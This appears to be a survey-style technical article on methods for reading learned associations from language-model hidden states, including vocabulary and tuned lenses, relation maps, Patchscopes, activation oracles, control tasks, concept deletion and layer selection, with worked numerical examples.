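The post includes an example close to a repeated pair. GPT-2's input was a sentence about one meaning of "plasma", followed by the start of a second sentence that repeated the words "when people say plasma". Just before the second "plasma", the model predicted the word correctly, but the projection ranked it low until the last layers. In another test, with text that repeated many times, the pattern showed up only in the upper half of the network.

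The result also depends on which token's state is projected, because the projection shows candidates for the token that comes next. In x y x, the target y should come directly after the cue, so the cue is a sensible place to look for it. In "Hungary is a country whose capital is", the token after "Hungary" is "is", so "Budapest" may be far down the list at "Hungary" even if the state there contains it.

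In early layers, the plain projection can miss content for several reasons:

- **Missing averages.** What later layers add is not zero on average, and without it the projection favours some tokens systematically. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits. Between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model it was only 0.0068 bits.
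- **Changed directions.** The same information can point in different directions at different depths. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in the hidden states grew less alike the more layers lay between them.
- **Unfinished computation.** The state may contain only an ingredient of the answer, such as a pointer to an item in a list, which later layers still have to turn into the target.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects the missing averages and the changed directions with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

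$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts the lens's weights until $p_\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's final prediction on ordinary text. This requires no labelled pairs, but the lens needs nearly 17 million weights per layer for a model with 4,096 numbers per token. A lens trained on one model also works fairly well on fine-tuned versions of it, so the same lens can be used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Training a new lens for the fine-tuned model could itself change the readings.

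The correction can greatly change the layer where a link seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst" when it completes the phrase about the best of times. With the plain projection, the relevant parts became readable only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, a feed-forward unit in layer 3 already favoured "worst", and one in layer 5 read as "opposite".

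*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that an attention head still scores low with either version if its contribution must first pass through a later feed-forward layer. The tuned lens can also show the eventual answer where the state still contains an intermediate step, because it is trained to match the final prediction.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed a different correction in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures how small changes to the state at layer $\ell$ change the last hidden states:

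$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in the other changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over all positions $t$, and over every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show a word that the model may use well after the next token. If $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged, the formula gives the plain projection again.

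In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the text. The lens works only for concepts that fit in one token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Its readings were noisy before that range and close to the model's output after it.

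The J lens isn't clearly better than the plain projection everywhere. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the plain projection beat it at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about large ones. But Anthropic's researchers also found the plain projection useful in practice, though less reliable in early layers, so it remains a sensible first check.

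### A map for one relation

"Hungary" is linked to Budapest as its capital, to the forint as its currency and to Hungarian as its language. A relation map picks out one of these links. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate everything the model does between the cue's state $s$ in a middle layer and the last hidden state $o$ with

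$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

where $r$ is the relation. They estimate $W_r$ and $b_r$ from eight example pairs. For each pair, they run the model on a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", preceded by the other seven examples, and compute the Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $s$. The average of the eight Jacobians is $W_r$, and the average of $o - (\partial o/\partial s)\,s$ is $b_r$. The factor $\beta$ makes up for the fact that the Jacobian underestimates how far $o$ moves. Multiplying the result by the output vectors gives a ranking of tokens.

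In an example with single numbers, if the model computed $o = s^2$, the slope at $s = 3$ would be 6 and the constant would be 9 − 6 × 3 = −9. For $s = 3.1$, the straight line gives 6 × 3.1 − 9 = 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but for $s = 10$ it gives 51 instead of 100. The method assumes that the model's computation for the relation is nearly linear over all the cues of interest.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the map's top token matches the model's prediction for a new cue. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, and the maps beat linear regression trained on the same number of examples. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, but GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, so a failed map doesn't show that the model lacks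 the link.

With a good map for each relation, a researcher can read different associations from the same hidden state. When GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the map for sports gave "basketball" and the map for universities gave "Princeton". The plain projection showed only candidates for the next word.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to word forms. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the scoring, counting a prediction as faithful if it matches the true answer rather than the model's. The two definitions give the same result in Hernandez and colleagues' tests, which used only facts that the model got right. They would give different results for a pair that the model has learned wrongly, and only a match with the model's answer would show what it has learned.

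The method doesn't suit arbitrary pairs such as "Politics" and "Shown". Such pairs share no common relation, so a map can't generalize from one pair to another.

### Similarity measures

Cosine similarity needs only the hidden states of the cue and the target at the same layer. It gives one number per pair and requires no training. Treating that number as evidence of a link assumes that the model links items by making their hidden states similar, but it could link them in other ways.

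A few dimensions with very large values can also outweigh all the others in the measure. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two dimensions that dominate the variation in its hidden states. For example, the invented states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, which falls to 0 without the first number. Subtracting the average state over many tokens removes the constant part of such dimensions. Comparing a pair with unrelated pairs at the same layer also helps, because these dimensions affect all of them.

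A broader version compares whole matrices. The researcher computes the similarity between every two items at one layer and then correlates these values with a second matrix, which may come from another layer, another model or a hypothesis. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. Here are invented similarities for two countries and their capitals:

| | Budapest | Poland | Warsaw |
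|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Budapest | | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Poland | | | 0.5 |

The layer mainly separates countries from cities. These values have a correlation of 0.81 with a matrix that has 1 for two countries or two cities and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation is only 0.06 with a matrix that has 1 for Hungary–Budapest and Poland–Warsaw and 0 elsewhere, which they should match if the layer grouped items by learned pair.

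There is still a trace of the pairs, since each country is closer to its own capital (0.6 and 0.5) than to the other capital (0.3 in both cases). The low correlation obscures this because similarity between the two countries counts as evidence against pairing. The fairest comparison for a learned pair is a mismatched pair of the same kinds of items.

Averages over groups need similar care, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap almost completely. *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024) tested whether the hidden states of true answers are, on average, as similar to those of other true answers as to those of false ones. It found a difference and concluded that true and false answers occupy separate subspaces, which a difference in averages doesn't establish.

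### Turning a hidden state into words

The last method uses a language model to put the contents of a hidden state into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copy a state from one prompt into another, as in activation patching, but write the second prompt so that its continuation describes the state. The copying step is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

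where $h_i^\ell$ is the original state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the state it replaces in the second prompt. The function $f$ can leave the state unchanged or adapt it to a different model. To look for a capital, the researcher could write "The capital of X is" and replace the state at X with the state at "Hungary".

Another of their prompts repeats tokens, as in "cat → cat; 1135 → 1135; ?", and the researchers replace the state at the question mark with the one they want to read. From layer 10 upwards, this recovered the model's next token better than either the plain projection or a trained correction in all four models they tested. The method needs no training, and it can show gradual changes. As a model processed the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander.

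Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the second run can add information. If the copied state only identifies Hungary, the later layers can retrieve Budapest from the weights, and the answer will be right even though the state didn't contain it.

An in-context association allows a cleaner test. For example, the first prompt can claim that the capital of Poland is London, while the second doesn't repeat the claim. Because the model's weights favour Warsaw, an answer of "London" to the second prompt must come from the state copied from the first. That answer still might not show that the state links Poland to London, because a state that contained "London" for some other reason could produce it too.

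Karvonen and colleagues train a describer model to answer questions about hidden states. They call it an activation oracle. It is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose states it reads, and its prompt contains a placeholder token for each state. At each placeholder they add the state $v$ to the oracle's own early hidden state $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

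The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some it answered questions about instructions hidden from it, in some it made yes-or-no classifications, and in others it predicted the words just before or after the tokens that the states came from.

To test the oracle on associations stored in the weights, Karvonen and colleagues used the models they had trained on invented people. They gave a model only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to identify, for example, that person's favourite food. Its accuracy was about 14% in the open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5.

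The open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned. But the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the links may not have been firmly present in the hidden states, and it is hard to say what a perfect method of reading them would have scored.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve the method by giving the oracle states from several layers and positions, training it on better conversations and adding the states more strongly. Reliability remains the main weakness. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that describers often answer from their own knowledge instead of the state. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026)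 cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. A concept missing from an oracle's answer may also still be present in the state, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out.

### Three readings of one state

An invented example shows how three of these methods can disagree. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the state at "Hungary" in some middle layer is $h = (2, 1, 2)$.

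A linear probe trained on states for Hungary and Austria has the weights (0, 0, 1) for Budapest and (0, 0, −1) for Vienna. The scores are 2 and −2, so the probe gives Budapest a probability of 98%.

Vocabulary projection uses the output vectors (1, 1, 0) for "Hungarian", (0, 2, 0) for "Vienna" and (1, −1, 0) for "Budapest". Their scores are 3, 2 and 1, respectively, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so "Budapest" ranks last.

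The state at "Budapest" is (−2, 2, 1), and the state at "Vienna" is (2, 2, 1). Their dot products with $h$ are 0 and 8, and all three vectors have length 3, so their cosine similarities with $h$ are 0 for Budapest and 8/9 ≈ 0.89 for Vienna.

So the probe picks Budapest, the projection picks "Hungarian" and cosine similarity picks Vienna. The arithmetic is correct in each case. The probe uses only the third number, which has no effect on the projection onto the output vectors. Cosine similarity uses all three numbers, and the first has opposite signs in the states for Hungary and Budapest, which cancels out what the two states share.

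A correction for the layer could settle part of the disagreement. Suppose that, on ordinary text, later layers tend to subtract the third number from the second. A tuned lens could learn this and turn $h$ into (2, −1, 2). "Hungarian" would then score 1, "Vienna" −2 and "Budapest" 3. Budapest's top score would be better evidence for the link than the probe's result alone, because the probe may only have detected Hungary.

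Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, found a similar conflict in Llama models. They trained linear probes to predict the atomic numbers of 50 chemical elements from the last token's state in prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is". The probes did well in middle layers, but with the plain projection in Llama-3-8B, "12" entered the top 50 tokens only in much later layers.

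Lei and Cooper conclude that middle layers hold the fact before the model starts to put it into words. That may be right, but the plain projection is least reliable in those layers, so some of the delay before the word appears could come from the method. A tuned lens would be a fairer test of when the word appears, though it might show the word too early.

| Method | Training needed | Typical failure | Question it answers |
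|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Many labelled states per layer | Learns the task itself, or recognises only the cue | Can a weighted sum of the state identify the target? |
| Difference of means | None beyond averaging; about 50 labelled questions can be enough | Picks up another property that differs between the groups | Does this candidate look more like a right pair or a wrong one? |
| Vocabulary projection | None | Misses content in early layers | Which tokens would the model favour if it stopped here? |
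| Tuned lens | Ordinary text, no labels | Skips ahead to the final answer | Which final prediction does this state point to? |
| Relation map | About eight pairs with the same relation | Fails when the model's computation is not close to linear | What does the state imply for this relation? |
| Cosine or matrix comparison | None | A few large dimensions, or the kind of item, dominate | Are paired items more alike than mismatched ones? |
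| Second prompt | None | The second run adds the answer from the weights | Can the model get the target from this state alone? |
| Trained describer | About a million examples in *Activation Oracles* | Guesses, or answers from its own knowledge | What can another model say about this state? |

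## How can one tell that a readout reports the model's own association?

When a probe outputs "Budapest" for the hidden state at "Hungary", the language model may have linked the two, or the probe may have learned the link from its own training examples. If a second model is used to describe the state, the answer may come from that model's own training. Most controls measure how well the same method does when it cannot use the original model's link.

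### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe twice, once with the real labels and once with random ones. In the second run, the control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

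$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose two probes predict the continents of 100 countries from a middle layer, and the researcher tests them on new prompts about the same countries. These are invented results:

| Probe | Real continents | Randomly reassigned continents | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large non-linear network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
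| Small linear probe | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

The large network is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached nearly all of that accuracy by memorising countries. The linear probe memorises poorly, so its 95% accuracy is better evidence that the states already group countries by continent.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed the network's accuracy on the real task but cut its accuracy on the control to 80.6%.

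Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorising them.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and a state containing the information, because a probe can't predict a label from a state that contains no information about it. They therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control tasks drops substantially when the probe is applied to a model with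 random weights, so this accuracy depends on the states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

These objections are sound if the goal is to measure information. For a learned pair, however, it matters whether the language model or the probe made the link. A trained probe can output "Budapest" from a state that only identifies Hungary, even if the language model has never linked the two.

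### Held-out pairs

Testing the probe on cues absent from its training rules out memorisation of those cues. With six equally common continents, the control probe would then be right about 17% of the time, because nothing it has learned applies to a new country. If the real probe still scored 90%, the new countries' states would have to share something with the states of other countries on the same continent.

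Arbitrary pairs such as "politics" and "Shown" share nothing of this kind, and a probe with one label per target has no trained weights for a target it hasn't seen. Selectivity doesn't help either, because the real pairing is as random as the control. A probe may memorise both equally well and have a selectivity near zero even if the language model has learned every pair.

One test is to give many cues the same arbitrary target. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 200 invented people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, such as favourite food. They trained a linear probe on the model's states for 160 people and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy ranged from 18% for country to 38% for food, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common values. Invented names offer few clues to a person's favourite food, so the probe was probably reading what the language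 model had learned in training. However, its advantage over guessing is modest, and would be smaller if some values were more common than others.

Another solution is to use in-context associations, pairing the same cue with different targets in different prompts. A probe that only detects the cue "politics" then can't predict whether the target is "Shown" or "Seven". Each prompt should contain several pairs, so that the probe can't identify the right target just by detecting which one is present.

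### What the text alone predicts

An input-only baseline tests whether the same answer can be produced without the hidden states. It can be a classifier given only the words or a language model given the prompt.

In September 2025, Li and colleagues used this baseline to test two methods that describe hidden states in words. Patchscopes inserts a state into a second prompt, and LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about states. The tests covered six relations, including a country's currency and an athlete's sport. For the baseline, the researchers gave the original text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model.

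| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the relations. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

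To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught one model, but not the describer, facts about made-up people. LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. Both methods scored zero when the names and attributes were invented.

The describers did succeed after the researchers also trained them on the invented people, with accuracies of 15% to 47% depending on the attribute. But they did about as well, 12% to 50%, when they read states from a model that had never learned about these people. The describers could retrieve the facts from their own weights using the names alone.

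Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found a similar problem in tests of whether models can monitor their own hidden states (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026). One test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, uses questions where the prompt contradicts a stored fact, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenter measures how strongly the hidden states favour each answer and sorts the results into three classes. The model sees 30 labelled examples and must predict the class of a new one.

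Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the starting vectors of just two words, such as "France" and "Rome". These vectors come from the lookup table, before any layer has processed the prompt.

| Strength to predict | Model | The model's own predictions | Input-only classifier | Always the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Stored answer | Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% | 42% |
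| Answer in the prompt | Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Answer in the prompt | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The classifiers had an advantage, since they trained on 450 examples. But input-only classifiers again typically matched or beat the models in a second test, where both had the same number of examples. That test used sentences about everyday moral choices, labeled by the main direction in which the hidden states varied.

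In another version of the second test, the labels came from a probe that separated moral from immoral acts. The models predicted these labels well. Singh and colleagues then trained the probe on randomly relabelled sentences, so that its direction no longer had a meaning the models could guess from the text. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

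Such results show that a test doesn't require access to hidden states, but they don't show that the states lack the information. Pimentel and colleagues prove that hidden states can never contain more information about a linguistic property than the text does, since the model computes them from the text. A perfect decoder of the text would therefore match any probe. For a learned association, that decoder would have to contain the association, so a fair baseline should be a probe of the same kind, trained on the text of the same examples.

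Starting vectors are also an imperfect stand-in for the text because the model learns them during training. They may already contain part of an association, as in the transformer without layers that links "Barack" to "Obama", so a baseline built on them measures what later layers add.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a better way to measure that addition. One probe sees the baseline $B$ together with the hidden state $h$, and the other sees the baseline with zeros in place of the state:

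$$\text{gain} = \text{performance}(B, h) - \text{performance}(B, 0)$$

Suppose the starting vectors identify the targets of half the pairs, and the middle-layer states identify the targets of the other half. Separate probes would be equally accurate, so subtracting one score from the other would suggest that the middle layer adds nothing. A probe with both inputs would identify every target, which is a gain of 50 points. (A baseline built from the model's output probabilities answers a different question, namely whether the states reveal more than the output does.)

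### Deleting the information

A removal test deletes what the probe reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For a probe direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the directions a linear probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%, so the larger drop wasn't just due to the number of directions deleted.

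A probe could also identify where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting this information didn't reduce the accuracy of BERT's word predictions. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't need at that point.

A removal test can fail by deleting too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why with a state that contains the same value twice, $(y, y)$. If the probe reads the first number, deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. In small models that tracked brackets or determined whether a string had an odd number of ones, new probes regained the original accuracy after one direction was deleted.

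Deleting any single direction lowered Pythia-160M's accuracy on the odd-or-even task by at most 3.6 percentage points on average. But deleting 256 of its 768 dimensions, chosen by repeated probing, removed 71% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions removed about 2%. This supports the use of probes, since the directions they found did affect the model's accuracy.

Merely weakening a direction isn't enough. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that new linear probes were exactly as accurate after the weakening as before, because they could compensate with larger weights.

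Deleting a probe's direction can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use features that merely correlate with the property, even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages those correlated features too, so the model may get worse for reasons unrelated to the property.

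Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found such damage when they repeated the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The iterative method removed 779 directions to delete grammatical relations, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

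The remedy was a more precise deletion called mean projection, which removes the difference between each class's average state and the average of the others, and so needs only one direction per class. Accuracy was 79% after this deletion, compared with 94% after deleting random directions. LEACE, an alternative that guarantees no linear information about the property remains, also had a larger effect than random deletion.

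Another check is to give the deleted labels back to the model and retrain the part that predicts words. This restored almost all of BERT's accuracy after mean projection, which suggests that deleting the property could account for the lost accuracy.

Non-linear information may still survive deletion. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its own deletion method with several new kinds of non-linear probe. On a set of biographies, none of three additional kinds predicted a person's gender more than 3.1 points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. This is strong evidence that the method removed the gender information, though another kind of probe might find some.

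Completely deleting an association from one layer may leave the answer unchanged if the model can retrieve the association by another path. An unchanged answer then shows only that the model can give it without the information at that layer.

### Directions that distort cosine similarity

Cosine similarity needs no training, so it can't memorise pairs. But if all the states share a large component, unrelated items can get high similarity scores.

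The shared component also makes real changes in similarity look smaller. Suppose two items have the states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and learning changes the second to (3, 1, 0). The raw similarity would rise only from 0.9 to 1. After centring, which subtracts the average state of many tokens, it might rise from 0 to 1. A change in the shared component alone could raise or lower the similarity of every pair.

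Such components are common. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds average similarities far above those of randomly oriented vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured an average similarity of 0.885 between random tokens in the last layer of GPT-2, and a single dimension accounted for 76% of it.

Centring doesn't help with a dimension that varies greatly from token to token. The centred states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. If the first dimension typically varies ten times as much as the second, dividing each by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is 0. Standardising combines the two corrections:

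$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of dimension $i$ over many tokens and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing a single dimension from one of BERT's late layers almost completely changed which tokens looked similar. The remaining dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities. The dominant dimensions affected the models' predictions much less than they affected cosine similarity, and standardised similarities agreed better with human judgements. These models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

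A constant component raises all similarities but largely preserves their order, so raw cosine can still be useful for comparing pairs within a layer. Comparing values across layers is riskier, because the shared component may differ between layers. Centring needs an average taken over a large sample, because subtracting the average of just the two states being compared would leave them pointing in exactly opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Standardising magnifies dimensions that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise.

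### Choosing the best layer

A study that tests every layer and reports the best result on the same data will overstate accuracy. Suppose a probe guesses at random between two targets on a test of 50 pairs. Its expected accuracy is 50% at any one layer, but the best of 32 independent layers would score about 65% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the overstatement is usually smaller in practice.

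Researchers should choose the layer on separate validation data and use the test data only once. Pimentel and colleagues selected probes this way, keeping the one of 50 that performed best on validation data and reporting its test result. The same rule applies to choosing a token position or method. If there are too few pairs for a separate validation set, researchers can repeat the whole search with scrambled targets and compare the best result from the real targets with the best results from the scrambled ones.

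Patchscopes tests often contain a similar error. Li and colleagues explain that the usual procedure inserts a state into each layer of the second run in turn, and counts the answer as correct if it appears in any of the resulting texts. With 32 independent attempts that each had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 28% of the time. On the shuffled facts, Patchscopes named the right board game 27% of the time, while the text-only baseline never did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of attempts and the small number of well-known board games.

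Even without this inflation, the "best" layer can be arbitrary. In Jiang's bracket task, probes reached 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so which one ranked first was a matter of chance. Deleting the probe's direction at one of these layers reduced the accuracy above chance by 12–14%, but deleting it at another in the same kind of model did not reduce it at all. Jiang therefore uses the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum.

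Reporting results for all layers avoids much of the problem of selecting a layer that scored well by chance. A broad rise across many middle layers is hard to explain by such a selection, but a high score at only one layer needs confirmation on new pairs.

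## What do middle layers contain that the last layer loses?

When researchers use hidden states as numerical summaries of texts, a middle layer usually works better than the last one. The last layer may have lost information, or it may still contain the information in a form that simple methods can't extract.

### Quality at different depths

Skean and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia and Llama 3, which are ordinary language models; Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention; and BERT. At each layer, they turned every text into a single vector, called an embedding, and tested the embeddings on 32 English tasks. Ten tasks involved choosing a label, such as the emotion a message expresses, and nine involved rating how similar two sentences are. The others involved grouping texts by topic, ranking them, and spotting duplicates.

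In nearly every task, some middle layer performed better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates such gains, but a single fixed depth does nearly as well. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on language and vision models. In language models, one site at 60% of the depth gave 86% of the improvement available from choosing the best site for each model and task. They chose that site using the same experiments, so it may do somewhat worse on new tasks.

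The researchers read each layer at eight points, and choosing the point as well as the layer improved the results substantially. Their fixed reading point is the normalised state just before the feed-forward part. Normalisation only rescales a state and can't add information, so some of the gain probably comes from making the information easier to read.

### Is compression the reason?

Skean and colleagues explain their result by saying that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but still retain most of what matters, while the last layer has become too specialised for the training objective. To support this, they computed seven measures at every layer. Three measure compression, meaning how few directions the hidden states occupy. One measures curvature, meaning how sharply the path from one token's state to the next changes direction. For the other three, which measure invariance,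 they damaged each text in two different ways, for example with typing errors, and checked whether the two versions still had similar states.

The main measure of compression is the entropy of the states within one prompt:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the states' total squared length along their $j$-th main direction. In Pythia, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. Across the layers of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, all seven measures were strongly related to the task scores.

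These relationships are weak evidence for the explanation, because any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to be correlated. Middle layers can also beat the last layer without a deep dip in entropy, as they do in Mamba, whose entropy stays fairly flat, and in BERT, whose entropy stays high. The paper's own theory suggests that too much compression makes different texts harder to tell apart.

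The dip may also have little to do with noise. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace it to a single token, the marker at the start of the text. Early in the network, the length of this token's state jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They prove that one very long state forces the entropy down, because the share of the main direction is at least

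$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

where $c$ is the squared length of the long state divided by the total squared length of the others, and $\alpha$ measures how closely the others line up with it, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens whose states are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Each direction has a quarter of the total squared length, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the first state grows to length 100, its share rises to 10,000/10,003 and the entropy falls to about 0.004 bits, even though the other three states have not changed.

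Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the marker. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. One token can therefore dominate the entropy, so the dip is poor evidence that middle layers have filtered noise out of the other tokens, though they may still do so.

### Lost, or harder to read?

Strictly speaking, the last layer loses no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts produce different hidden states, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from them. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the last layer's states at all positions together determine the input, under conditions that GPT-2 meets. Anyone with the weights and those states could therefore recover the text and rerun the model to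 get the states of every middle layer.

Even if the last layer's state at "Hungary" identified only Hungary, rerunning the model would retrieve Budapest from the weights. Recovering Budapest this way is little help to someone looking for a learned association in the state itself. The practical question is how much computation a reader needs to extract the association. A good test is to use a more powerful reader on the last layer. If it then extracts the association as well as a reader does from the middle layers, the information was still there.

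Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, report results that allow a rough version of this test. They compared several ways of using the layers of four models with 0.4 to 8 billion weights. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| What the method uses | Five classification tasks (accuracy) | Eight sentence-similarity tasks (correlation × 100) |
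|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 55% | 47 |
| Best single layer | 63% | 59 |
| Last layer with a small trained network | 80% | 43 |
| All layers, combined by the Cayley-Encoder | 88% | 62 |

In classification, training a small network on the last layer raised accuracy by 25 points. With this network, the last layer beat the best single layer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, so it still contained much that the simpler method had missed. But the comparison favours the last layer, because the middle layers were tested without a network. A fair test would train the same kind of network on each layer.

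In sentence similarity, the trained network never beat the best single layer, and it did worse than the untouched last layer in 24 of 32 cases. A good network should at least be able to preserve its input, so the poor results probably came from the network or its training rather than from information lost in the last layer.

Ulanovski and colleagues propose combining layers with a method called the Cayley-Encoder. It treats each layer's average state as a point in a graph, links each point to four others, and trains a small network that passes information along the links. In classification, it beat the last layer by 33 points and the best single layer by 25. It beat the network trained on the last layer by only 8 points, which is a better estimate of what the other layers add, though part of that lead could come from a better network design.

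The researchers conclude that the layers contain complementary information. However, all layers contributed about equally to the encoder's predictions, so the middle layers had no special role in their analysis. Combining layers also does not always help, since a simple weighted sum did worse than the last layer alone in 11 of the 20 classification cases. All these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

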